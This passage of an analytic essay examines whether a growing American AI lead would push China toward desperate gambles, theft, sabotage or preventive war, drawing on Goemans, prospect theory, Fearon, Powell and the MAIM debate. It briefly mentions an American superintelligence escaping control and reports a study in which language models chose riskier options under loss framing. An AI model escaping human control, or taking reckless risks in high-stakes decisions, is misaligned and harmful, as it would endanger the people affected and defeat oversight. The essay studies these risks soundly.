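The country would do much better by settling, but a ruler who cares only about staying in office fights on. The same ruler would be very cautious if things were going well. If settling guaranteed +5, they would choose it over any gamble that might end below 0, no matter how good the average outcome.

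### Which rulers have a reason to gamble

In *War and Punishment* (2000), Goemans argued that rulers also consider what will happen to them after they lose office. Some retire quietly, while others face exile, prison or death. He divided regimes into democracies, dictatorships and mixed regimes. In mixed regimes, several groups compete for power but much of the population has no say.

A democratic ruler who accepts a moderate defeat may lose office but can expect to remain free. A dictator can suppress the opposition and may survive a moderate defeat. The ruler of a mixed regime is likely to lose power and suffer further punishment even after a moderate defeat, so a disastrous defeat is hardly worse for them.

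As an invented example, suppose that staying in office is worth 0 to the ruler, losing office is worth −40, and losing office and being punished is worth −100. Fighting on brings a 20% chance of victory and an 80% chance of disaster, and a disaster causes any ruler to lose office and be punished.

| Regime | Value of settling | Value of fighting on | Ruler's choice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dictatorship | 0 | −80 | Settle |
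| Democracy | −40 | −80 | Settle |
| Mixed regime | −100 | −80 | Fight on |

Democratic rulers avoid this kind of gambling only if a disaster would bring them further punishment besides losing office. If the democratic ruler would only lose office, fighting on would be worth −32 instead of −80, and they would gamble too.

Goemans found that wars lasted longer and killed more soldiers when the losing side was a mixed regime. *Regime Type, the Fate of Leaders, and War* (2010), by Debs and Goemans, relied less on the three regime categories. In its model, rulers concede more when the outcome of a dispute has less effect on their hold on power and when losing power is less dangerous for them. Debs and Goemans report that the model correctly predicted which kinds of non-democratic regime were more likely to go to war.

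Other work suggests that a ruler's personal situation matters as well as the regime. *Political Life Cycles and Dispute Onset* (Valenzuela Correa and Smith, 2025) models democratic rulers who usually avoid international disputes but gamble when they are in unusual danger of removal. In the model, supporters become more loyal the longer a ruler stays in office, especially where the ruler depends on a small group. In a dissertation on civil wars, Prorok (2013) argues that rulers blamed for starting a war have the strongest reason to prolong it. A successor can more easily blame the predecessor and settle.

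This theory gives only limited reason to expect a Chinese gamble. China excludes most people from power and suppresses opposition effectively, so it looks more like one of Goemans's dictatorships than one of his mixed regimes. A Chinese ruler could probably survive coming second in AI. A gap in AI is also easier to conceal or deny than a lost war. A gamble would be more likely if the ruler had personally promised to win the race and had rivals in the Communist Party who were ready to exploit a failure.

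It would also be greater if Beijing thought the United States would use superintelligence to overthrow the Party. Even a secure dictator would then be in the position of the mixed regime's ruler, because a moderate defeat would no longer be possible. Aschenbrenner's proposed promise not to interfere in rivals' affairs is therefore important to his plan, because a Chinese ruler who believed it would have much less reason to gamble.

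### Why a likely loss makes people take risks

In prospect theory, people judge results as gains or losses from a reference point rather than by how much they end up with. Kahneman and Tversky (1984) give the example of a $20 coin-toss bet, which people normally see as a chance to win or lose $20 rather than as a small change in their total wealth. The reference point is often what a person has now, but it can also be what they expected or felt entitled to.

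Tversky and Kahneman (1992), in *Advances in Prospect Theory*, estimated how people value gains and losses from the choices of 25 graduate students. Their median estimates give these formulas:

- Value of gaining x = x^0.88
- Value of losing x = −2.25 × x^0.88

Because the exponent, 0.88, is less than 1, each additional dollar matters a little less than the one before. The 2.25 represents *loss aversion*, meaning that a loss hurts more than twice as much as an equal gain pleases.

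A certain loss of 50 and an even chance of losing 100 or nothing have the same average loss. The certain loss has a value of −2.25 × 50^0.88, or about −70. Losing 100 has a value of about −129, which is less than twice as bad. People also underweight moderate and high probabilities, so a 50% chance of a loss counts as only about 45%. The gamble is therefore worth about −59, and a person with these values prefers it to the certain loss.

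The students' choices fit this pattern. For the median student, an even chance of losing $100 was as bad as a certain loss of $42. The formulas also imply that people will risk a larger average loss to avoid a certain one. A sure loss of $100 is as bad as a 64% chance of losing $200, even though the gamble loses $128 on average.

Loss aversion doesn't cause this gambling, because the 2.25 multiplier applies equally to both options. It makes people more cautious when a gamble could bring either a gain or a loss. The median student would accept a 50% chance of losing $100 only if the other 50% was a chance to win at least $202.

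The pattern also reverses when a loss is unlikely. People treat a 5% chance of a loss as if it were about 11%, so a 5% chance of losing 100 is worth about −14 to them, while a certain loss of 5 is worth about −9, and they prefer the certain loss. Prospect theory therefore predicts that a ruler will gamble to escape a loss that looks probable, but it doesn't predict recklessness in general. A ruler might overweight a small chance of catastrophe from a hasty AI deployment and hold back, though Tversky and Kahneman add that people sometimes ignore very small probabilities.

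### Japan's decision for war in 1941

Political scientists have applied these findings to governments for decades. *Prospect Theory in International Relations*, a student survey of the field, draws on Jack Levy's work on how a reference point divides decisions into gains and losses. Rose McDermott used the theory to study American decisions, including the failed 1980 attempt to rescue hostages from Iran, according to the encyclopedia article *Prospect theory*. Taliaferro's *Balancing Risks* combines prospect theory with a theory of how states seek security, and uses both to explain why great powers keep putting lives and money into failing ventures abroad. His cases include Japan's war in China and its decision to fight the United States.

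By the summer of 1941, Japan had been fighting in China for four years without winning. In July it moved troops into southern Indochina, and the United States froze Japanese assets and cut off oil. To get the oil back, Japan would in effect have had to give up its gains in China. Instead, it attacked the United States, which, as HistoryNet points out, could outproduce it in every category of weapon and had a homeland Japan couldn't threaten.

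Prospect theory explains the decision by the leaders' reference point, which was the empire they already had. Compared with that, withdrawal was a certain loss. War could end in a much worse loss, but it offered some chance of losing nothing. Researchers who analysed transcripts of the leaders' discussions found that the riskiness of a policy recommendation was related to the reference point used. This supports the theory, though it is hard to tell cause from effect, because a minister who already wanted war had reason to describe the alternative as a loss.

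The 1992 estimates also fit the case only if the Japanese leaders thought their chances in a war were considerably better than one in ten, or that withdrawal was nearly as bad as defeat. Suppose withdrawal was a certain loss of 100, and war carried a 90% chance of losing 200. By the formulas, war would be worth about −185 and withdrawal about −129, so even a ruler who followed prospect theory would withdraw.

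Jeffrey Record's *Japan's Decision for War in 1941* explains the decision without claiming that leaders take bigger risks when they face losses. He argues that people too readily assume the Japanese were irrational. In his account, Japan's alternatives to war were economic suffocation or surrendering its empire on the Asian mainland, and the Japanese and American governments both miscalculated. A leader with ordinary attitudes to risk might choose war if every alternative looked ruinous.

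Hotta (2013), in *Japan 1941*, focuses more on how the leaders behaved as a group. Many of them privately doubted that Japan could win, but none would take responsibility for stopping the war. General Tojo told the prime minister that a man must sometimes jump from the high platform of Kiyomizu Temple with his eyes closed.

Japan's rulers may also have been gambling for resurrection. Army officers had murdered several leading politicians in the 1930s, so a ruler who gave up China had reason to fear for his life. The case shows that a government can knowingly take a terrible risk rather than accept a loss, but with so many possible explanations, it doesn't establish that prospect theory is the reason.

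The Japanese case is also an imperfect guide to China's position in AI. Without oil, Japan's navy would eventually have been unable to sail, so the country's leaders had to act quickly or lose the ability to fight. A shortage of advanced chips slows China's AI companies, but it doesn't threaten the country's survival on a similar timetable.

### Would second place feel like a loss?

Anyone applying prospect theory to China has to decide what its rulers compare their position with. Suppose a country can be certain of a position worth 50, or take an even chance of 0 or 100. The 1992 estimates give these values:

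| Ruler's reference point | Certain 50 | Even chance of 0 or 100 | Ruler's choice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0, where the country started | +31 | +24 | Certain 50 |
| 50, where it is now | 0 | −19 | Certain 50 |
| 100, where the ruler expected it to be | −70 | −59 | Gamble |

The options are identical in every row, but the ruler gambles only if they expected to be first. Because the choice depends on what the ruler expected, an analyst can easily explain any decision afterwards by saying that a ruler who gambled saw a loss and one who was cautious saw a gain. Tversky and Kahneman acknowledge that there is no formal theory of how people frame their choices. A fair test would need to establish the reference point from documents written before the decision, such as official targets for AI.

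A ruler can also get used to being second. China has been behind the United States throughout the present AI boom, so its rulers may already treat second place as normal. In that case, a steady gap would make them cautious, while a sudden widening might make them gamble. A China that had almost caught up and then fell back could be more dangerous than one that had never come close. However, Levy and others argue that people adjust slowly to losses, so a ruler might resent a lost position for years.

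It is also unclear how far the results for individuals apply to governments. The students chose alone, among gambles of at most a few hundred dollars, and were paid the same whatever they chose. Governments take advice and argue, which could correct an individual's bias or, as in Hotta's account of Japan, stop anyone from voicing doubts. *Gains and losses in the eyes of the beholder*, a dissertation on foreign policy decisions, cites Levy's warning that prospect theory isn't a complete theory of decision-making. The theory aims to explain which option people choose, but not how they reach the decision.

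### The thin literature on AI

Hardly anyone has applied either explanation in detail to a state falling behind in AI. Many writers make a similar claim without explaining why it would be true. For example, *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) describes how competitors may risk extinction to avoid defeat. It uses the Cold War arms build-up as an illustration, but that example is about competitive pressure on both sides, not about how losing changes a ruler's choices.

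The closest discussion is Karl Mueller's chapter in a RAND collection, *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025). Writing about preventive attack, Mueller says a state losing the AI race might accept losses to inflict larger ones on its opponent, which he compares to trading a rook for a queen. He stresses that what rulers believe about the race matters more than the true gap. But he doesn't ask whether the ruler would lose office, or whether a ruler would feel a loss more strongly than an equal gain.

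Formal models of the race usually leave out rulers. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) treats the United States and China as the two main actors. A model like this can't represent gambling for resurrection, because that requires a ruler whose interests differ from the country's. Tan argues that rivals would deploy dangerous AI to forestall each other, but this argument applies to frontrunners as well as laggards, and it relies on strategic calculation instead of a psychological response to loss.

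Researchers have also used prospect theory to study the choices of AI systems. In *An analysis of AI Decision under Risk* (2025), language models usually took more risks in geopolitical scenarios when the options involved losses, but they generally matched the other side's moves and almost never chose to escalate. In a sports scenario with similar options, they chose the riskiest one 85.6% of the time when facing losses. This suggests that the subject of a decision can strongly affect the models' choices, but it is very indirect evidence about how a government in Beijing would act.

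The experiment in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* is closer to the subject, but it also doesn't test either explanation. Its participants had no office to lose, and their measured attitudes to risk didn't predict how often they chose the unsafe option.

### What a Chinese gamble might involve

A ruler gambling for resurrection wants a policy with a real chance of changing the result, even if it usually fails. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, weakening safeguards can't overcome a large lead, so it makes sense as such a gamble only when the lead is small.

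Such a gamble would also be hard to distinguish from ordinary competition. In the RAND collection, Miles Brundage points out that leading American companies already cut corners. By 2025 they typically allowed days or weeks for outside tests of new models, while two years earlier they had sometimes held models back for many months. Shorter tests in China would therefore not prove that its rulers were desperate.

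Hasty deployment offers a larger possible gain. A government could give a poorly understood system control over cyber operations, weapons or the development of the next AI system, and hope that it worked. Fear of catastrophe might deter a state, as in Roussel and colleagues' model, but it would deter a ruler less if they expected to lose power, and perhaps their life, without the gamble. A whole state could also be less deterred if its enmity toward its rival were high enough. IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* argues that an American superintelligence that escaped control would be no better for China than American dominance.

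Another option is to bet on a different technology. China could move money from large language models to an unproven kind of chip or a new approach to AI that needs much less computing power. This could be a gamble, with a poor average result and a small chance of overtaking the United States, but it needn't endanger anyone. Other bets would endanger people. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* suggests that automated decisions to launch nuclear weapons might appeal to weaker states that are losing ground, and cites the Soviet "dead hand" system as a precedent. *Taxonomy to Regulation* (2024) similarly warns that states afraid of falling behind technologically may rely on weapons and strategies that are more likely to escalate a conflict.

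China may also have a much safer choice. Mueller suggests it could be content to let the Americans reach AGI first, expecting to copy the technology and put it to better use. A ruler who could count on this would have little reason to gamble for resurrection, and might not see second place as much of a loss. Measures that stopped China from copying could therefore make gambling more attractive, even as they widened the American lead.

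In *Intelligence Rising*, a role-playing game that simulates an AI race, states that were behind frequently gambled by starting a conflict near the end to stop a rival from making its dominance permanent. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024) describes lessons from years of running the game. Players generally portrayed China as at least as careful about AI safety as the United States, but states that were behind started conflicts even when safety work had gone well.

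## The case that a growing gap provokes theft, sabotage or attack

Most of the gambles in the last section were bets on a laggard's own technology. A laggard can also act against the frontrunner, as players of *Intelligence Rising* did when they started conflicts near the end of the game. Those players faced no real consequences, but political scientists have a well-developed theory of why a real government might attack a rival whose power is growing, and several writers have applied it to AI. Theft is cheaper than an attack and carries less risk of war.

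### Why a state might fight over future weakness

War destroys some of what the two sides are fighting over, so both could usually do better by agreeing on a similar division without fighting. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), Fearon asked why governments that understand this still go to war. One of his answers is the *commitment problem*. Both sides may know of a bargain they would prefer to war, but one of them will later have a reason to break it, and no higher authority can enforce it.

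Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, worked out when this leads to war. Suppose, with invented numbers, that two states share something worth 100 points a year. A war would destroy 10% of it for good and give the rest to the winner. The laggard has a 50% chance of winning a war now. Next year, when the frontrunner's new technology is ready, that chance will fall to 30% and stay there.

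If the laggard fights now, it can expect 0.5 × 90 = 45 points a year. If it waits, the frontrunner could later expect 0.7 × 90 = 63 points from a war, so it will demand at least 63 in peace and leave the laggard no more than 37. The laggard therefore does better by fighting now, although an equal split would have given each side 50.

The frontrunner would promise an even split for ever, but the laggard knows that the frontrunner won't keep the promise once it can get 63 points. Handing over all 100 points this year wouldn't be enough either. The laggard would get 55 points more this year than if it fought, but 8 points less every year after that, which would cancel out the gain in about seven years.

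As a rough rule, war becomes tempting when the expected fall in a state's chance of prevailing is larger than the total cost of fighting, with both measured as shares of the stake. Powell's exact condition, for states that care enough about the future, is D(1 − d) > d. D is the fall in the chance of winning and d is the share of the stake that war destroys. In the example, 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18, which is more than 0.10. The formula gives these thresholds:

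| Share of the stake that war would destroy | Fall in the chance of winning that makes war tempting |
| --- | --- |
| 5% | More than about 5 percentage points |
| 10% | More than about 11 points |
| 25% | More than about 33 points |
| 40% | More than about 67 points |
| 50% or more | No fall is large enough |

A state that starts with an even chance can lose at most 50 points, so by this rule it never gains from going to war if fighting would destroy a third or more of the stake.

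The shift has to be fast as well as large. If the balance moves slowly, the frontrunner can keep the laggard satisfied with concessions. This is one reason people who expect AI to improve itself very quickly worry more about war than people who expect it to spread gradually through the economy.

In Fearon's account, the laggard can attack even when each side knows exactly what the other wants and the laggard doesn't expect an invasion. It attacks to avoid the peace it would have to accept later, when its rival was stronger. To reassure Beijing, Washington would therefore have to convince it that the United States has no plans to attack and also wouldn't use its new strength to dictate terms on Taiwan, trade or anything else.

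Fearon's example is Germany in 1914, whose rulers feared the growth of Russian military power. Russia could have promised to restrain itself in the Balkans, but a stronger Russia would have had little reason to keep the promise. Fearon thinks this fear made German rulers more willing to risk war. He doesn't think it was enough to cause the war, because they seem to have hoped at first that Russia would back down.

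He also describes a way out, in which a state whose power is growing gives some of its new strength away. In Europe, in the nineteenth century and earlier, states that gained territory sometimes allowed their rivals compensating gains for this reason. Stafford and Trager's pact, in which the frontrunner passes older discoveries to the laggard, would work in a similar way, though they designed it to prevent a race rather than a war.

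Powell describes two related dangers. A state may prefer war if staying armed forever would cost more than fighting once to remove the threat, which could matter if Beijing expected to match American AI spending indefinitely. An advantage to striking first can also make peace unstable, even when the long-run balance isn't changing. In the earlier example, if whichever side attacked first had a 56% chance of winning, each side could expect 0.56 × 90 = 50.4 points from attacking first. Together they would need at least 100.8 points to keep the peace, but there are only 100 to share, so no division would satisfy both. Fearon doubts that a first-strike advantage is often the whole cause of a war, but it leaves fewer deals that both sides would keep.

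### What the laggard can see

In the example, the frontrunner could have foreseen that building its new technology would bring an attack, in which case it would do better not to build it. Debs and Monteiro made this point in 2014. *Commitment Problems and Preventive War*, from Political Violence at a Glance, explains that a rival's threat of war will deter a military build-up if the rival can see all of it and the build-up takes time to produce results. Preventive war therefore requires uncertainty. Because a state may try to change the balance in secret or under a cover story, its rival has to decide what to do with incomplete evidence, and may attack a state that was not trying to change the balance.

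AI fits this theory awkwardly. Other governments can see large data centres, but what the software inside them can do is much harder to see. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* points out that nobody can count AI the way they count planes or missiles, and that tests of its abilities are imprecise. A rival could watch most of the investment and still not know whether the dangerous shift was two months or ten years away.

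In the RAND collection by Kreps and colleagues, Sarah Kreps argues that this period of ambiguity is the main danger, more than AGI itself. She suggests that a faster and more open race could be more stable, because states would spend less time guessing. Miles Brundage, in the same collection, thinks the speed is the danger. Debs and Monteiro's theory supports Kreps more on openness than on speed, because a build-up that produces results quickly leaves the rival less time to make its threat and gives the builder more hope of finishing first.

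### Deterrence by threatened sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) is the best-known application of this reasoning to AI. Dan Hendrycks is an AI safety researcher, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang then ran the data company Scale AI. They argue that if a state tries to gain sole control of superintelligence, its rivals have a reason to stop the project before it finishes. The state can dominate them if it keeps control of the system, and the system may destroy them too if the state loses control.

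Hendrycks and colleagues argue that a state that bids for AI dominance should expect its rivals to sabotage the attempt. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction, in which each superpower held back because the other could destroy it in return. The rivals' possible responses range from spying, through covert and open cyberattacks, to strikes on data centres and wider hostilities. Hendrycks and colleagues think physical strikes would probably be unnecessary.

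They think the great powers are already in this situation, because AI projects are so hard to protect. Burying a data centre could take three to five times as long as building an ordinary one and push total spending to several hundred billion dollars. A buried centre would still be exposed to hackers and disloyal staff. Rivals could also sabotage it during construction, or threaten something else the builder valued.

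Hendrycks and colleagues apply this argument to the AI Manhattan Project that the US-China Commission recommended in 2024. Satellites would easily spot the site, and the researchers don't believe China would wait for the United States to finish and then accept its orders. They expect such a project would typically lead to extreme escalation.

They predict both that China would attack an American bid for dominance and that the United States, knowing this, wouldn't make the bid. If the second prediction is right, the gap that would provoke an attack never opens. This resembles Debs and Monteiro's case of a build-up that the rival can see from the start.

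The second prediction requires both governments to believe in the threat. Hendrycks and colleagues say as much and propose ways to make the arrangement dependable:

- Each side would make clear what it would do at each stage of a dispute, so that neither mistook a limited act for the start of a war.
- Governments would put large data centres far from cities.
- They would agree not to fortify their AI projects, much as the superpowers limited missile defences in 1972.
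- Inspections would help them tell a bid for superintelligence from a data centre that runs consumer chatbots.

None of this describes American policy at the end of 2026, so either the White House doesn't expect serious sabotage or it thinks it can cope.

### Why the case for racing is also a case for stopping the racer

Katzke and Futerman (2025), in *The Manhattan Trap*, reach a similar conclusion by a different method. They take the assumptions of people who want to race and ask what follows if those assumptions are true, without trying to show that superintelligence is near or would be all-powerful.

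The case for racing, as they describe it, assumes that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage, even over a nuclear power. It also assumes that governments understand this and act to protect their own survival. If both assumptions are true, neither the United States nor China can safely let the other get there first, and China has reason to stop the race by force if it can't win.

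They find only three conditions under which the United States could race without a serious risk of war.

1. China might not have realised what superintelligence means. In that case it isn't racing, and the United States has no need to race either.
2. The United States might keep its progress secret. Katzke and Futerman think this unlikely, because China could watch energy use, supply chains and the movements of researchers.
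3. China might think it had a good enough chance of winning that it needn't risk an attack. That requires a very close race, with no spare time for safety.

The third condition directly challenges the hope that a decisive lead would calm the race. Aschenbrenner wants a gap large enough for the United States to slow down and for China to see that it has lost. According to Katzke and Futerman, that is when China has the most reason to attack, since it no longer has a reason to wait.

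Their argument applies only to a race for superintelligence, and they say the United States can pursue a general technological advantage without such a race. The argument also depends on a sudden jump in military power. If the advantage built up gradually, rivals could keep up, or could interfere long before it became decisive.

Katzke and Futerman think that both countries would do better to hold back, and they give an example with these payoffs:

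| | China holds back | China races |
| --- | --- | --- |
| United States holds back | 10 each | United States 0, China 2 |
| United States races | United States 2, China 0 | 1 each |

Each side prefers to do what it expects the other to do. Holding back gives it 10 rather than 2 if the other holds back, and racing gives it 1 rather than 0 if the other races. They call this a trust dilemma. The two sides can escape it by checking what the other is doing, even if the checks are imperfect.

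Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, set out the payoffs as supporters of racing see them. A state gets 4 if it races alone, 3 if both sides hold back, 2 if both race, and 0 if it alone holds back, so racing is better whatever the other side does. Katzke and Futerman's payoffs differ mainly in treating a lone win as a poor outcome rather than the best one. They rate it poorly because the lone racer may provoke a war, lose control of its system, or give the few people who run it enough power to end democracy at home. Someone who thinks all three dangers are small will see little reason to accept their conclusion.

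Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also oppose racing, and they count preventive war among its risks. They think such a war is especially plausible if the frontrunner won't or can't commit to not dominating others, which is Fearon's commitment problem. The online essay *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* also links the risk of war to this problem, and argues that the risk is significant before one state builds superintelligence.

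### Would China really attack?

A rival with a reason to attack may still find the risk too great, because the United States has nuclear weapons. Powell's rule gives some idea of how much that matters. Suppose China considered a limited strike on American data centres and expected to lose 2% of everything at stake from the strike itself. If it also saw a 5% chance that the conflict would become a nuclear war that destroyed everything, its expected loss would be about 7%, and a fall of about 7 points in its future chances would make the attack tempting. If it put the chance of nuclear war at 30%, its future chances would have to fall by about 46 points.

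These numbers are invented, and the rule fits a limited strike only loosely, since it assumes that war settles the dispute for good, while a strike on data centres would mostly gain China time. But the calculation shows how much the decision to attack depends on whether Chinese rulers think they could contain the conflict. *Why Racing to Artificial Superintelligence Would Undermine America's National Security* (Katzke and Futerman, 2025) suggests that Beijing might expect to be able to launch a limited attack without provoking a full nuclear response from Washington. That would be an extraordinary gamble, though perhaps less so for a government that saw the alternative as permanent subordination.

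Fearon himself doubts that the shift in power would be large enough. In his chapter in the RAND collection, he argues that AGI wouldn't let a state reliably destroy a well-prepared rival's nuclear weapons in a first strike, or build a perfect defence against them. Nobody could test the strike or the defence in realistic conditions, and the defender could use decoys and other ways of delivering its weapons. So even a country with an enormous economic and military lead couldn't safely invade a nuclear power. If Chinese rulers agreed, they would have less to fear from coming second.

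They might not agree, and Karl Mueller's point that beliefs matter more than the true gap applies here too. A government that wrongly thought its nuclear deterrent was about to fail would have the same reason to attack as one that was right.

*The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Burdette and Demelash, 2025), a RAND working paper, sets out the variables that make preventive attack more or less likely and applies them to AGI. The newsletter Import AI concludes from it that the race makes war more likely if people believe in powerful AI. In the newsletter's view, this leaves AI experts with an awkward choice, because teaching political leaders how much AI could change the world might help them prepare but could also give them a motive to attack.

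Disbelief in superintelligence may currently make an attack less likely. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* argues that superintelligence is still theoretical and that policymakers are likely to dismiss it as science fiction. It also argues that it is hard to imagine a government risking nuclear war over an activity that looks harmless, citing Burdette and Demelash and a post by Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney, *Mutual Sabotage of AI Probably Won't Work*. But it adds that a government might accept that risk, as the United States did in the Cuban missile crisis, rather than let a rival gain a decisive advantage. This would be especially likely if the rival's AI were visibly and rapidly improving itself.

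Other critics accept the motive but doubt that sabotage would work as a deterrent. The essay *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* restates objections that its author and two RAND colleagues raised earlier. Neither country can hit the hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. Intelligence about the other side's progress is unlikely to be good enough to justify starting a war, partly because there is no obvious point at which to attack. The threat probably wouldn't stop a state from developing AI, particularly if it thought it could finish first.

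Analysts also disagree about whether cyberattacks alone would be enough. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* contrasts the confidence of Hendrycks and colleagues with the views of Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, and of David Abecassis. Abecassis's *Refining MAIM* (2025), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, examines what changes MAIM would need to meet the conditions for deterrence.

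The most damaging objection seems to be that there is no obvious point at which to attack. Under nuclear deterrence a state responds to a visible act, the launch of a weapon, but under MAIM it would have to respond to a stage in software development that experts argue about. Katzke and Futerman expect a superintelligence project to look very different from ordinary AI work because it would need huge dedicated facilities. In the RAND collection, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe say nearly the opposite of AI in general, that its military and civilian uses are often functionally identical. American experience so far fits their view better, since the companies trying to build AGI also sell chatbots and coding tools, and a rival can't easily tell which data centre poses the threat.

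This uncertainty weakens deterrence, but it doesn't rule out an attack. A state that couldn't tell when to strike might do nothing, or it might start early with small, deniable acts of sabotage. Mueller points out that covert attacks are hard to deter by threatening punishment, because the victim may not know whom to punish. He describes two other approaches. The victim can make attacks less likely to succeed, through stronger defences, concealment and quick recovery, or it can give the rival a reason to leave the project alone, for example by sharing technology with it. Concealment is risky if Debs and Monteiro are right, since a hidden project is the kind that can lead to war.

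*The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) would put resilience and avoiding disaster ahead of winning the race, which would make the size of the American lead a secondary concern.

The leading state might also attack. *Riesgos geopolíticos en una carrera hacia la inteligencia artificial general*, a summary of a paper on responses to the AGI race, raises the case of a state that reaches AGI first and then faces challenges to its new dominance. If that state expected its rival to catch up within two years, its chances of winning a conflict would soon fall, and the commitment problem would apply to it too. A large but temporary lead could therefore tempt it to use force before the rival caught up. Aschenbrenner's promise of non-interference would work only if the United States resisted this temptation and China believed the promise.

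### Theft as the cheaper response

A laggard has much less need to attack the frontrunner if it can steal the frontrunner's work. Katzke and Futerman think that stealing a finished model could quickly close much of a technological gap at very little cost.

A wider gap makes theft more worthwhile. Suppose each month of catching up is worth 1 point to the laggard, and trying to steal the frontrunner's best model sets it back 2 points but has a 25% chance of closing the whole gap. Theft then brings an average of 1.5 points if the gap is six months, which is too little to justify the attempt, but 3 points if the gap is a year, which is enough.

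Suppose the frontrunner merges its laboratories into a single, heavily guarded project, and the chance of a successful theft falls to 10%. If the gap is one year, an attempt gains the laggard only 1.2 points, so it gives up. But if the merger also widens the gap to two years, an attempt gains 2.4 points and is worthwhile again. Forethought can therefore consistently expect that a single project would be harder to steal from and that China would try harder.

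Heavy security also slows the frontrunner. Isolating computers from outside networks and watching staff closely are expensive, and Katzke and Futerman warn that these measures may deter the best researchers. Concentrating everything in one place could make a military attack easier. Katzke and Futerman doubt that any precautions would be enough, since people make mistakes, take bribes, give in to threats or change their minds about the work. The Manhattan Project leaked important information to the Soviet Union despite its wartime secrecy.

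Katzke and Futerman conclude that an American project faces a dilemma. If rivals can steal from it, they can keep up, and the money spent on it buys a much smaller lead. If they can't, the lead may grow large enough to provoke an attack. A rival might also steal enough to feel safe without drawing level, which is roughly the position Mueller suggests when saying China could be content to copy the Americans. But theft on that scale would still narrow the lead, leaving the United States less time to slow down for safety.

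*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* cites Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum for the stronger claim that espionage could make any advantage short-lived. If that is right, preventive war becomes harder to explain, because a rival that expects to copy the frontrunner soon has little reason to risk a nuclear exchange. How far copying would close the gap is a separate and difficult question.

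Keeping a project secure also makes it harder to reassure rivals. An inspection thorough enough to convince China that an American project wasn't a bid for dominance might reveal something worth stealing. Hendrycks and colleagues hope that AI systems could eventually inspect sites and report only whether each one was following the rules, but they call this speculative.

If the House committees' allegations of November 2026 are right, Chinese developers have already chosen a kind of copying that carries almost no risk of war. But the accusation comes from one side of the rivalry, and it doesn't show that a growing gap caused the copying, since copying a better model saves money even for a company that is only slightly behind.

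## The case that China follows its own plans whatever the gap

Chinese companies may have reason to copy American models however small the gap is, and some China specialists think the size of the gap matters just as little to Chinese AI policy in general. In their view, Beijing mainly wants to spread AI through Chinese industry and stop depending on foreign technology, and it would want both whether the United States was six months or three years ahead. If they are right, a wider lead would change Chinese effort less than either side of the debate assumes.

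### Factories before AGI

The journalist Garrison Lovely made an early version of this argument in November 2024, on the day the US-China Commission proposed its Manhattan Project. Commissioner Jacob Helberg had told Reuters that China was "racing towards AGI". Lovely searched the Commission's 793-page report for evidence and found only a handful of mentions of AGI, all in passages recommending that the US race to build it.

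In 2017, China's State Council published an AI plan that set the goal of leading the world by 2030, with an AI industry worth 1 trillion yuan in that year. Lovely put this at about $190 billion, not far above the $155 billion that one forecaster already expected for the Chinese market. He took the target as a sign of ordinary industrial ambition, because a country that expected to build AGI would expect far more money from it, but he said he wasn't claiming to know that China was not racing. A plan from 2017 is weak evidence of what China's rulers thought seven years later, after ChatGPT had changed most people's expectations.

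Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, gave more recent evidence to a House committee in April 2026. "The goal of Chinese policymakers is not to achieve AGI," he said in his testimony, *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* (Chan, 2026). He thinks they want a general-purpose technology for factories, hospitals, laboratories, schools and government offices. Some companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, talk about AGI, but Chinese policymakers and the industry as a whole care more about making models cheap to run, getting people to use them, and putting them into robots, cars and other machines.

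China's main programme for adopting AI is "AI Plus", which the State Council launched in August 2025. In Geopolitechs' *A Davos Discussion on China's "AI+" Policy*, the Chinese academic Gong Ke points out that the policy document mentions neither AGI nor chips. He says the government understands the importance of both but puts more emphasis on adoption.

A country with these aims resembles the laggard in Stafford and Trager's model that is far behind but keeps doing research because ordinary advances are useful in themselves. For example, a Chinese factory robot would be no less valuable to China if the United States led in AGI.

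### The contrary reading

In *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing's AI Strategy* (2025), Matthew Johnson of the Jamestown Foundation reads the same documents very differently. He argues that AGI is a top priority for the Communist Party, and that Beijing treats frontier research and widespread adoption as two halves of one strategy.

Johnson traces the goal back to the 2017 plan, which listed general AI models among its research topics. In 2020 the city of Beijing and two national ministries backed a new institute for general AI. In 2023 the city promised to pool computing power and explore "new paths toward AGI", and Shanghai started its own programme in April 2025. That month Xi Jinping told the Politburo, the Party's top decision-making body, to "seize the decisive opportunity and win the advantage" in AI. Johnson also quotes Alibaba's chief executive, Wu Yongming, who presented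 a roadmap to superintelligence in September 2025. Wu called AGI a certainty and artificial superintelligence the ultimate goal.

Some of this evidence is weaker than it looks. The Chinese term that Johnson translates as AGI can also mean "general-purpose AI". One of his examples is a 2023 competition in Inner Mongolia for *applications* of general AI, which came with a centre for integrating the technology into industry. Where AI Plus doesn't mention AGI, he infers the goal from what it says about AI agents and large models. Wu was speaking for a company that sells computing power, not for the Party. Still, the local programmes and the institute are real, so the Chinese state does have some interest in AGI.

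Johnson and Chan disagree about what China wants, but not necessarily about how it responds to a lead. Even if Beijing has been working towards AGI since 2017, it has still been following its own plan, and a larger American lead might change little.

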